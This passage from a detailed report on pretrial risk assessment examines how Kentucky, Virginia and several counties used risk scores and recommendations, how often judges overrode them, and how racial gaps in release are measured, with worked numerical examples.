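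Stevenson traces these early claims to truncation, meaning the researchers stopped counting before the newer cases had finished. The 2012 notice appeared about a month after the second year ended, so someone arrested in May 2012 had at most two months to miss a hearing or be rearrested, while most cases from the earlier year had already finished.

Suppose that every case lasts six months, that arrests are spread evenly over the year and that 1% of released defendants miss court in each month of their cases. The true rate is 6%. An analyst finds that rate for the first year, because all its cases are complete, but stops counting the second year's missed court dates on December 31 of that year. By then, people arrested from January to June have had their full six months, and 6% have missed court. People arrested from July to December have had three months on average, so only 3% have. The analyst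 reports a rate of 4.5% for the second year and concludes that failures fell by a quarter, although defendants' behavior did not change.

The error can also hide a real increase. If the monthly rate rose to 1.2% in the second year, the true rate would be 7.2%, but the analyst would report 5.4%. The analyst could avoid this by waiting until the cases close, or by counting only failures within, say, 60 days of release in both years and excluding anyone released less than 60 days before the count.

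### Back to old habits

By 2016 more than half of the gain in non-financial release had disappeared. The bill had left judges' discretion intact, so they were free to return to money bail. They may have done so because they paid most attention to the recommendation when it was new, or because they learned that nobody objected to overrides. The state also changed risk assessment tools partway through the period, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

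Because the effect faded in Kentucky, any estimate of how strongly a recommendation affects judges depends on which years are studied. A study of the first year or two would have found a large effect, and a study of the fifth year a much smaller one.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

House Bill 463 ensured that judges heard the risk level of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and it also recommended releasing them. Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the points scale stayed the same, and excluded offenses for which the bill required police to issue citations.

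Albright's first design, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the bill recommended nothing. Lenient bail (no demand for money) rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group, from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half. It rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. The design assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved together without the bill. They did before the bill, but the scale had changed in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check.

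Albright's second design uses only defendants close to the cutoff. Reed, the invented defendant with 13 points, is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only Reed had a recommendation of release. Simply comparing the two would be misleading, because Reed is also labeled "moderate" and the other defendant "high," and about 60% of people just above the cutoff have a felony conviction, compared with 40% just below it. Both differences existed before the bill, so Albright measured the gap in the use of lenient bail at the cutoff before and after June 2011 and took the difference, a method called differences-in-discontinuities.

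She did the same at the lower cutoff, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely lenient bail was just below each cutoff than just above it.

| Cutoff | Gap before the bill | Gap after the bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
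| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The first row shows an increase in lenient bail of 6.2 percentage points, or about 40%, since only 16% of people with 14 points on the risk score got it. If judges had always heard the risk level, this increase is the effect of the recommendation. But if some judges first heard the levels because of the bill, it also includes the effect of hearing them.

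The second row helps correct for this. At the lower cutoff, the gap before the bill was 80% as large as the gap after it (7.9 divided by 9.9). Albright infers that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. At the upper cutoff, the label's full effect can therefore be at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), and the bill added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

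That range is less exact than it looks because it ignores sampling error, relies on few cases from before the bill, and assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cutoffs. Even so, the two designs agree about people like Reed. The first implies that their chance of lenient bail rose from 18% to about 28%, and the second puts it at about 29% just below the cutoff after the bill. A recommendation changed the decision for perhaps one in ten of them, and judges still ordered money bail or detention for about seven in ten.

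### Whether the recommendation shifts blame

Albright attributes this effect to the blame judges expect for their mistakes. If a judge releases Reed and he robs someone, everyone can see her mistake, whereas a needless detention stays hidden. When release is recommended, she risks less blame for releasing him because she can say she followed the legislature's recommendation.

In Albright's model, a judge sets harsh bail if

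P_d × c_d < P_m × c_m

where

- P_d is the chance that harsh bail will keep the defendant in jail.
- c_d is the cost to the judge of jailing someone.
- P_m is the chance of misconduct if she sets lenient bail.
- c_m is the cost to her when someone given lenient bail commits misconduct.

Suppose that bail of $2,500 has a 50% chance of keeping Reed in jail, and that he has a 20% chance of misconduct if the judge lets him go. If c_d is 1 and c_m is 3, her expected loss is 0.5 from harsh bail and 0.6 from lenient bail, so she sets harsh bail. If the recommendation lowers c_m to 2, her expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.4, and she lets him go, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. She would still set harsh bail for a defendant with a 30% chance of misconduct, because her expected loss from lenient bail would be 0.6.

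Albright found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even among defendants whose risk label could give a judge almost no new information. These were people arrested for a misdemeanor who had zero points, about 7% of cases, and a judge could tell within seconds of picking up the telephone that they were low risk. This result and the increase at the cutoff are evidence against the theory that a recommendation works only by giving the judge information about risk. Under that theory, a judge who already knew that Reed was "moderate" would learn nothing from the recommendation and shouldn't change her decision.

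A recommendation can also change how risky a judge thinks defendants are. "Moderate" is vague, and a judge who hears that the state wants moderate-risk defendants released may conclude that they are safer than she had thought. Albright's model omits this effect, which could explain part of the increase for people like Reed, but not much of the increase among defendants with zero points, because judges needed no reassurance about them.

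Her tests don't rule out two other explanations. First, a judge may defer to the legislature because she thinks it is entitled to decide how many people the state should jail. In the model, this would raise c_d instead of lowering c_m. If c_d rose from 1 to 1.5 and c_m stayed at 3, the judge would make the same decisions about Reed and the riskier man as she did when the recommendation reduced her blame. Her decisions depend only on the ratio of c_d to c_m, so bail records can't show which one changed. Second, a judge may just find it easier to agree with the recommendation than to give even a brief reason for departing from it.

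Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. She cites a report that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee case in which the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. The study of elections in the mid-Atlantic city gives some further support. Shortly before elections, when judges there had most to fear from blame, they became more likely to follow recommendations to detain.

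Judges' return to old habits fits the blame theory less well, because a recommendation that protected them from blame in 2011 should still have protected them in 2016. Perhaps they found that it protected them less than they had hoped. The evidence that recommendations change decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that blame is the reason, and Albright calls her results only "consistent with" that explanation. A court could test the explanation by issuing the same recommendation to all its judges but requiring only some of them to give reasons for departing from it. This would at least measure how much of the effect comes from convenience.

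Albright also cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates in immigration detention fell by half after the US immigration agency stopped its tool from recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so Hausman can't separate the effects of the two changes, but such a large drop is consistent with recommendations having a strong effect.

### Release without a judge

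The second reform took the decision away from judges in minor cases. Under the program, then called Administrative Release, a pretrial officer releases an eligible defendant on recognizance without calling a judge. It began in a few counties in September 2013 and became mandatory statewide in January 2017. Albright (2025) studied it in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*

To qualify under the 2017 rules, a defendant needed a new arrest (not one on a bench warrant, for example), charges limited to certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, and a combined PSA score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. About 21% of cases met all three conditions. Shoplifting and driving on a suspended license were typical charges. Reed would not qualify, because assault is a violent charge. A 22-year-old shoplifter who had missed court last year and had once served a sentence for a misdemeanor would not qualify either,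 because he would score 8.

Before the program reached their counties, judges released only 19.8% of eligible defendants on recognizance and required 32.9% to post money. Most of the rest got unsecured bail, with nothing to pay up front.

Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants within each of 99 counties, before and after the program started. Release on recognizance rose by 50.5 percentage points and money bail fell by 20.6 points. Eligible defendants spent 43% fewer hours in jail, even though 76% of them had already been getting out within a day. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

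For every 100 eligible defendants, about three more missed court, and the group spent about 86 fewer days in jail, or 26 fewer days for each additional missed hearing. If the estimate for new arrests is right, the reduction was about 120 days for each additional arrest. Whether this is a good trade depends on how someone weighs the harms, but a person who thinks a missed hearing is as bad as 10 days of unnecessary detention would favor the program, at least if most of the avoided days in jail were unnecessary.

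These figures probably understate the effect of automatic release on eligible people. Albright had to infer eligibility from court records and misclassified some cases, and the counties that started early did not always apply the rules. In counties that joined in January 2017, release on recognizance rose from about 20% to 90% of eligible cases.

Some counties had relied mostly on money bail and others on unsecured bail, so Albright could also estimate the effect of replacing each with automatic release. Replacing unsecured bail got people out sooner, because no one had to contact a judge first. It hardly changed their behavior, which suggests that the threat of a debt the court might never collect had deterred almost no one.

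Replacing money bail had larger effects. It got 47% of these defendants out within a day who would otherwise have stayed longer, although bail was typically only a few hundred dollars. Of those who would otherwise have come to court, 12% missed a hearing. Of those who would otherwise have had no new arrest, 4.6% were arrested again, though whether this result is statistically significant depends on the method. Albright estimates that 10 people were spared a longer stay in jail for each new arrest.

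Some of the people who missed hearings might otherwise have been in jail that day, and others might have posted bail and come back for their money. If the 47% accounted for all the new absences, about a quarter of that group would have missed court, not far above the 21% failure rate implied by KyPolicy's figure for released Kentuckians. But many of them would have got out later anyway, and people in this program are lower risk than average, so the money probably brought some defendants back. If so, the mid-Atlantic study's assumption that owing bail money makes no difference to behavior after release was unjustified. A harsh override that sets bail at $500 can prevent a missed hearing even if the defendant pays right away.

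### Whether Kentucky's overrides were mistakes

The rise in missed court dates after 2011 does not vindicate the judges who had been demanding money, because releasing more people will usually produce more missed hearings however well or badly judges choose whom to detain. Even Judge Pryor, whose ranking matched the tool's, would see more missed hearings if a law led her to relax her cutoff.

Testing the overrides would require comparing the judges with the tool at the same release rate, which neither Stevenson nor Albright did. The number of overrides cannot replace that comparison, because it depended heavily on where the state set its cutoff.

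In Albright's data, lenient bail became steadily less common as scores rose from 0 to 5 but was about equally common at every score from 6 to 13. Judges were told only that defendants in the higher range were "moderate" risk, and they apparently couldn't tell someone with 6 points from someone with 13. If misconduct rises with the score within that range, a court could have released the same number of moderate-risk people with less misconduct by starting with the lowest scores. What else judges knew about defendants might have made up for the missing detail, but Albright did not compare misconduct at each score. Withholding the scores from judges would be partly to blame for any additional misconduct.

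Automatic release comes closer to a test because it shows how people behave when no judge can detain them, but it shows this only for the group as a whole. Suppose a county automatically releases 100 eligible defendants, 22 of whom miss court, and a judge would have demanded money from 33 of the 100. If 15 of the 22 are among the judge's 33, her group missed court at a rate of 45%, compared with 10% for everyone else. If only 5 are, the rates are 15% for her group and 25% for the others, so she would have demanded money from the lower-risk group. The county's records would be the same in both cases because nobody recorded which defendants she would have chosen.

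The program shows that requiring money bail from low-level defendants prevented few new arrests. Someone who cares mainly about crime would therefore have little reason to defend these orders, at least for this group, even if judges chose the riskiest people.

### Kentucky's practice in 2025 and 2026

Kentucky's handling of arrests still reflects both reforms. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), a presentation by the head of the state's pretrial agency, within 24 hours of booking, staff complete a PSA and check whether the defendant qualifies for automatic release, now called the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. If the defendant does not, an officer contacts a judge.

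Judges now receive more information than the judges in Albright's study of recommendations heard. According to Darcy, the officer provides the police citation with its account of the incident, the defendant's record in and outside Kentucky, and a report with the PSA scores and a recommendation. The judge can still depart from the recommendation. Darcy, Dufeck and colleagues described the same arrangement to legislators in 2025 in *Pretrial Services Overview*, stressing that the PSA only assists judges, who must also consider the factors listed in the bail statute. Under a separate law, described in FindLaw's *Judicial guidelines for pretrial release of moderate-risk or high-risk defendants*, judges must consider but need not follow the state supreme court's guidelines when they set terms of supervision for these defendants.

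Automatic release has expanded since Albright studied it. The Kentucky Court of Justice's public guide, *Pretrial Services*, lists certain Class D felonies, the state's least serious felonies, alongside the misdemeanors. The pretrial agency also texts released defendants to remind them of their court dates, and emails or calls those without cell phones. These reminders might prevent some of the missed hearings that automatic release adds, without requiring anyone to post money.

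Legislators have considered rewriting the rules again. House Bill 327 (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025) would require the pretrial agency to use a validated tool to sort defendants into low, moderate and high risk. It does not seem to have advanced, since LegiPlex's bill-tracking entry, *AN ACT relating to pretrial release* (2026), lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred on January 12.

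A budget law, HB 504, has had more effect. Glasgow News 1's *Kentucky Judicial Branch reshapes specialty, juvenile and pretrial services after HB 504* (2026) reports that the courts are eliminating specialized positions in the pretrial agency and moving to regional teams, partly to improve the information judges receive. Since 2017, some of the agency's staff had calculated risk scores while others interviewed defendants and called judges. If the reorganization merges those jobs, the officer who speaks to the judge may again be the one who calculated the score. That officer would have less room to adjust the score than officers had under the old scale, because none of the PSA's nine inputs comes from the interview.

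## Evidence from Virginia and from single counties

Kentucky's 2011 law set a single risk-score cutoff for all charges. Virginia's guidelines, the Praxis, use both the risk score and the charge, and judges can depart from them in either direction. The state tested an early version in an experiment. Researchers elsewhere have studied single counties, some of which recorded how often judges followed a recommendation.

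### Virginia's tool and the Praxis

Marie VanNostrand developed the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument in 2003 from 1,971 cases in seven of the state's cities and counties. The revised version dates from 2016. *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018), a state official's presentation, lists its eight factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Felony drug, theft or fraud charge | 3 |
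| Already under supervision in the community | 2 |
| Pending charge | 2 |
| Criminal history | 2 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed at arrest | 1 |

The officer adds up the points, then looks up the total and the charge in the Praxis. "Monitoring" means a reminder of each court date and a check for new arrests. The higher levels add meetings with an officer, monthly at Level I, every two weeks at Level II and weekly at Level III.

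| Points | Nonviolent misdemeanor | Drunk driving | Nonviolent felony | Violent misdemeanor | Violent felony or firearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Level II |
| 3–4 | Release | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Level III |
| 5–6 | Monitoring | Monitoring | Level I | Level I | Detain |
| 7–8 | Level I | Level I | Level II | Level II | Detain |
| 9–10 | Level II | Level II | Level III | Detain | Detain |
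| 11–14 | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain |

Reed, the invented defendant charged with misdemeanor assault, would get 2 points for his open case and 2 for his record, assuming he isn't already under supervision. The Praxis would recommend release with monitoring. Without his job he would score 5, and the recommendation would include monthly meetings with an officer. If the police had charged him with a violent felony, losing the job would change the recommendation from weekly meetings to detention.

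Under the Praxis, the charge can outweigh the risk score. Someone with no points and a violent felony charge gets closer supervision than someone with 8 points and a nonviolent misdemeanor charge. A judge who overrides the Praxis may therefore accept the risk score and disagree only with how the table treats the charge. The Indiana tables that Lowder and colleagues collected also gave the charge more weight than risk. Lowder and colleagues estimate that, at typical rates of compliance, risk assessments explain only 20% to 36% of the variation in decisions.

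Rose also gives outcomes for 14,383 defendants under pretrial supervision in 2013 and 2014. At the lowest risk level, 1.9% missed court and 2.2% had a new arrest. At the highest level, where the Praxis always recommends detention, 8.6% missed court, 14.2% had a new arrest, and 24.1% broke the terms of their supervision, though some people may be counted in more than one of these figures. These rates could understate the danger of releasing everyone at the highest level, because the riskiest defendants may have stayed in jail and supervision may have prevented some misconduct.

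### The 2015 experiment

*Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) evaluated an earlier version of the Praxis, which was used with the original tool and its five risk levels. Twenty-nine Virginia pretrial agencies were randomly assigned either to use the guidelines or not to use them.

According to Rose's summary, officers in the Praxis agencies followed its recommendations 80% of the time. They were 2.3 times more likely than other officers to recommend release at a first appearance, and judges working with them released defendants "1.9 times more often." The 1.9 is probably an odds ratio, because courts released 65% of defendants in a 2005 sample from ten Virginia agencies, and 1.9 times that rate would exceed 100%. Multiplying the odds of release by 1.9 would raise a 65% release rate to about 78%.

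Among supervised defendants, those in the Praxis group were also 1.3 times less likely to miss court or be arrested again. They were 1.2 times less likely to fail when failure also included breaking the terms of supervision. If the guidelines both increased release and reduced misconduct, that would be a better result than any in Kentucky or Dane County.

Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's 2011 law, objects that the tool's developer, VanNostrand, helped evaluate it, that 29 agencies are too few, and that the evaluation omits important details. VanNostrand's involvement makes an outside check more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The missing details make such a check difficult.

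The small number of agencies weakens the evidence on misconduct more than the evidence on release. Suppose release rates would vary across agencies with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points even if nobody used the Praxis. With half the agencies in each group, luck alone could commonly produce a difference of up to about 9 points, no matter how many defendants the agencies handled. An increase from 65% to 78% would exceed that by about 4 points. But if 15% of supervised defendants normally fail, reducing their odds of failure by a factor of 1.2 lowers the rate by only about 2 points. If failure rates vary across agencies with a standard deviation of 5 points, luck could easily produce a difference that large.

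Another weakness of the misconduct comparison is that the Praxis changes who receives supervision. Moving the safest people off supervision would raise the failure rate among those who remain, while releasing safe people whom judges used to jail might lower it. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that guidelines can change what officers recommend and judges order, but weaker evidence that they reduce misconduct. It doesn't test overrides, because judges in both groups could decide as they liked.

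### Evidence from sentencing

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) is a more detailed study of how Virginia judges use risk scores, but it covers sentencing rather than pretrial decisions. In the early 2000s, the state added a risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for offenders who scored below a cutoff. The study compared offenders just below and just above the cutoff, who were nearly identical in risk. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

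Judges still jailed or imprisoned more than half of the people whom the tool recommended diverting. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after the state adopted it. Overall, incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. If the scores had helped them identify the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, as judges did in Kentucky.

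One explanation is that judges were reluctant to imprison young people, who tend to score high because age is among the best predictors of crime. After the state adopted the tool, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 points relative to that of older offenders. Simulations suggest it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations. One was that incarceration makes people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel out the benefit of locking up those at highest risk. They found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the tool predicts poorly. Their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions, though both it and the state's score could still sort many offenders by risk.

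Suppose a 20-year-old man and a 45-year-old man with the same criminal record commit the same theft, and the tool recommends diverting only the older man. A judge diverts the younger man too, because she thinks his age makes him less to blame. If he steals again, a study of reoffending would count her override as a mistake. But she may have knowingly accepted that risk, and sentencing judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. To call her decision an error, a researcher would have to say how much blame should count relative to the risk of future crime.

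This defense is weaker for bail judges, since they may not use bail to punish. Stevenson and Doleac nevertheless expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people before trial, and they argue that the New York simulation may therefore have overestimated judges' prediction errors. The criticism is fair, because the simulation counts only missed court dates and crime. But this reluctance explains less of the mid-Atlantic results, because most judges there did worse than the tool even when the researchers analyzed age groups separately.

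Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, and those just above the cutoff did receive sentences 34% longer than those just below. Yet sex offenders' average sentences and incarceration rate fell after the state adopted the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. This resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky and is just as hard to separate from other explanations.

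### What happens when a county adopts a tool

Many county studies compare a court before and after it adopts a risk assessment tool or switches to a new one. They measure the combined effect of the score, the recommendation, any accompanying training and judges' overrides, which can help a county decide whether to adopt a tool. But if little changes, judges may be ignoring good advice or correcting bad advice, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

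Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, began scoring most defendants on January 14, 2013. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares people booked into jail shortly before and shortly after that date. The county had not publicized the date, so defendants could hardly have timed their arrests around it. The two groups were similar in age, race, criminal history and income, apart from a few small differences that chance could explain.

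The tool used six factors: age, past failures to appear, previous time in jail, employment, stability of residence and drug abuse. Officers used the score to decide whether they favored release and, if they did, sent the judge a recommendation.

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release on a non-financial bond | +3 to +5 |
| More than two days in jail before the case ended | about −3 |
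| New arrest for a nonviolent crime | about +1 |
| New arrest for a violent crime | −0.1 to −0.4 |

The first two effects were statistically significant and seemed to be larger for poor defendants, as one would expect if the policy spared them from having to find bail money. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the policy had begun on each of 910 earlier dates, and about 98% of these false dates produced a smaller rise in non-financial release than the real one did. The increase in nonviolent arrests was not robust. If it was real, about one more defendant per 100 was arrested for a nonviolent crime, while the county kept three fewer per 100 in jail beyond two days.

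The effect on release lasted only about two months. Judges and officers had received training around the time the policy began, so they may have paid attention to the scores while the training was fresh. The study doesn't report how often judges rejected officers' recommendations, so the effect could have faded because judges rejected more of them or because officers recommended release less often.

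Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, show how easily researchers studying the adoption of a risk assessment can mistake the cause of a change. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, replaced Virginia's tool with the PSA in June 2014. The researchers used trends from the previous two and a half years to predict what would have happened without the switch. The county released more people and used less money bail than predicted, with no sign of an increase in missed court dates or new charges.

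However, most of the change in release conditions came at an earlier stage, when a magistrate decides whether to release someone soon after arrest and staff have not yet prepared the PSA report. The county was also training magistrates and judges and changing other policies, so the researchers conclude that the PSA itself could have had only a small effect on judges' decisions. A simple comparison of release rates before and after June 2014 would not have shown this.

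Supporters of risk assessment often reply that the tools work when judges use them. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* bases this argument partly on research in Indiana. According to Bechtel and colleagues' summary of that research, defendants with a risk assessment were more likely to get non-financial release than those without one, and when judges followed the guidelines, defendants were also released at higher rates and spent less time in jail. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because if guidelines recommend release for most people, most decisions that follow them will be releases, whether or not the recommendations are wise.

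### How often judges override, and in which direction

The table gives override rates for places that recorded both recommendations and decisions. The figures for a large southeastern county come from Bechtel and colleagues, and those for New York City from Data Collaborative for Justice. We calculated the numbers in parentheses from the published counts and percentages. They show what the override rate would be if judges differed from the recommendations only in strictness, releasing the same number of people but overriding in only one direction.

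| Court | Harsh overrides, as a share of release recommendations | Lenient overrides, as a share of recommendations against release |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% (2%) | 54% (0%) |
| Dane County, PSA shown | 11% (0%) | 48% (27%) |
| Southeastern county | 19% (0%) | 55% (50%) |
| New York City, misdemeanors | 17% (15%) | 25% (0%) |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | 49% (45%) | 11% (0%) |
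| New York City, violent felonies | 70% (68%) | 4% (0%) |

The courts define "release" differently. In New York City it means release on recognizance, so an order for supervised release counts as a harsh override. In Dane County it means a signature bond, and in the mid-Atlantic city it means getting out of jail. In the southeastern county, the recommendations come from pretrial officers, because the county's table never recommends detention.

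New York's tool recommended release on recognizance for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, and judges granted it to 25%. If judges had granted it only to people the tool recommended for it, they would still have rejected 54 of every 79 recommendations, or 68%, which is close to the actual 70%. Nearly all of these harsh overrides therefore reflect disagreement about how many people to release. Judge Pryor, who ranked defendants as the tool did but released fewer of them, would produce the same pattern. The judges may also have ranked people badly, but we can't tell from the override rate.

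In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, judges released almost as many people as the tool recommended, so the overrides mostly reflect differences over whom to release, along with who could pay bail. Researchers can therefore have more reason to question judges' predictions in a court with few overrides than in one with many.

New York's overrides also vary by charge and borough. In violent felony cases, judges followed 48% of recommendations for release on recognizance when the charge was assault, but only 11% when it involved a weapon. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of these recommendations and Manhattan judges about 40%. Judges were also less likely to follow the recommendation if the defendant had a prior conviction, a prior warrant or no current address, although the tool had already taken these factors into account.

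People charged with violent felonies in New York return to court more often than others. Among those whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance and judges released, 92% attended every court date. This is evidence against treating a violent charge as a sign that someone will miss court. But the figure excludes people whom judges jailed, who might have attended less reliably. The records also don't show whether judges looked at the recommendation, so judges may have made some of these "overrides" without considering it.

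### Whether the overrides were mistakes

Bechtel and colleagues also tracked outcomes for 1,575 people in the southeastern county who were released and whose cases had ended. The table groups them by the pretrial officer's recommendation.

| Outcome | Officer recommended release | Officer recommended detention |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| New arrest | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| New violent arrest | 2.7% | 6.1% |

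People released against the officer's advice had more than twice the rate of new arrests, but 83% of them had no new arrest. Once the researchers adjusted for PSA scores and demographics, the officer's recommendation was no longer a statistically significant predictor of any of the three outcomes. The officers may have added little to the scores, but their advice could still have contained useful information, because the adjusted estimate for new arrests is consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to about twice the odds.

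These figures also can't show whether judges should have followed the officers more often, because nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if released, and about half of all the cases in the study were still open.

In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) studied a large southeastern county that used Virginia's tool and found the opposite tendency. According to Bechtel and colleagues, judges agreed with the tool in less than half of cases and often imposed harsher terms than it recommended, adding money bail. There was little evidence that detention became shorter or non-financial release more common after the county adopted the tool. Overrides were also associated with more pretrial failure.

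That association is consistent with overrides doing harm, but it has other explanations. Judges may have imposed harsher terms on people who really were riskier than their scores, some of whom then paid bail and committed misconduct. The judges would then have been right about the risk, even though bail failed to prevent the misconduct. Tests of a tool's accuracy don't show whether overrides do harm either. *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) examined how well the PSA predicted outcomes for released defendants, not whether judges improved on it.

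The evidence from Pittsburgh is better because its Municipal Court assigned cases to judges at random from 2017 to 2019 (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*). In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Age, previous occupation and the area a judge represented helped predict which judges would comply, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation in compliance unexplained.

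The judges who complied most with the risk assessment released more than three times as many defendants as those who complied least, but recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Chance determined which judge each defendant got, so the lenient judges probably did not just have safer defendants. The finding suggests Pittsburgh's harsh overrides jailed many people for little or no gain in public safety.

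The comparison doesn't show that the tool ranks defendants better than the judges do, because the two groups of judges released very different numbers of people. A judge who ignored the tool but released as many people might have done equally well. Because assignment was random, researchers could test this by comparing each Pittsburgh judge with the tool at that judge's release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did in the mid-Atlantic city.

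## Do overrides widen racial gaps?

A judge might override the tool more readily for defendants of one race than another. Riley suggests that risk assessments may increase discrimination, perhaps because overrides more often favor white defendants. The opposite claim is that the tools are biased, because they score criminal records that reflect uneven policing, and that judges reduce the effect. Both claims can be true, even of the same court, because researchers measure racial gaps in three ways.

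### Three comparisons

The simplest way to measure a racial gap is to compare the raw release rates of Black and white defendants. The comparison can also be limited to defendants with the same risk score, or to defendants with the same misconduct potential. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, uses the last of these. By its definition, a tool may be discriminatory if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct.

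Suppose a court has 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and its tool recommends release for everyone with a low score. In both groups, 10% of low scorers and 50% of high scorers would commit misconduct if released.

| | White, low score | White, high score | Black, low score | Black, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 8 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Would not | 72 | 10 | 54 | 20 |
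| Total | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

A judge who follows every recommendation releases 80 white and 60 Black defendants, a raw gap of 20 percentage points. There is no gap between white and Black defendants with the same score. But among people who would commit no misconduct, she releases 72 of 82 white defendants (88%) and only 54 of 74 Black defendants (73%). Among those who would commit misconduct, she releases 44% of white and 23% of Black defendants. The average of these two gaps, weighted by the number of people in each category, is 16 points.

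The next table shows how overrides would change each measure. A positive gap favors white defendants.

| What the judge does | Raw gap | Gap at the same score | Gap at the same misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Also releases half the high scorers of each race | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Detains half the low scorers of each race | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Detains 10 low-scoring Black defendants | 30 | 17 (low scorers) | 27 |
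| Releases 10 harmless high-scoring Black defendants | 10 | −25 (high scorers) | 6 |

The judge in the last row treats people with the same score differently by race, but she comes closest to treating people with the same misconduct potential alike. The second and third rows show that even-handed overrides can halve the gap, whether lenient or harsh. A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because the harsh overrides achieve it by jailing 70 more people.

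In the first row, Black defendants who would not commit misconduct if released are more than twice as likely to stay in jail as white defendants who would not. The third comparison uses this gap to measure how the harm from the court's mistakes is divided between the races. Critics can object that the judge did nothing unfair, since nobody can see at a bail hearing who would commit misconduct, and the scores were equally accurate for both races. Whether the judge treated defendants with similar records alike is a separate question, which the second comparison tests.

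The third comparison is also harder to make, because researchers can't observe the misconduct potential of people in jail. For each race, they need to know μ, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Then

release rate of people who would commit misconduct = (share released who commit misconduct) / μ

release rate of everyone else = (share released who don't) / (1 − μ)

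with both shares taken from all defendants of that race. Court records supply the shares, and researchers can estimate μ by extrapolating across judges, as they do when comparing judges with the tool. Errors in μ matter. If a researcher put it at 20% for the invented court's Black defendants instead of the true 26%, he would calculate that the rule-following judge released 68% of the harmless ones, not 73%, and would exaggerate the gap.

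The same three researchers applied this approach to New York City's judges and attributed about two-thirds of the raw gap in release rates to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential. The judges had a release assessment in their case packets, so the result combines the effects of the tool with those of overriding it. The researchers also tested a machine-learning model on the city's data and found that it discriminated against Black defendants by this measure, even though its training data excluded race. Removing overrides would therefore not necessarily remove the gap.

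### Kentucky: a recommendation followed unevenly

After Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail for most defendants, this kind of release became more common, especially for white defendants. Stevenson found that the racial gap in these releases grew from about 2 percentage points to about 10.

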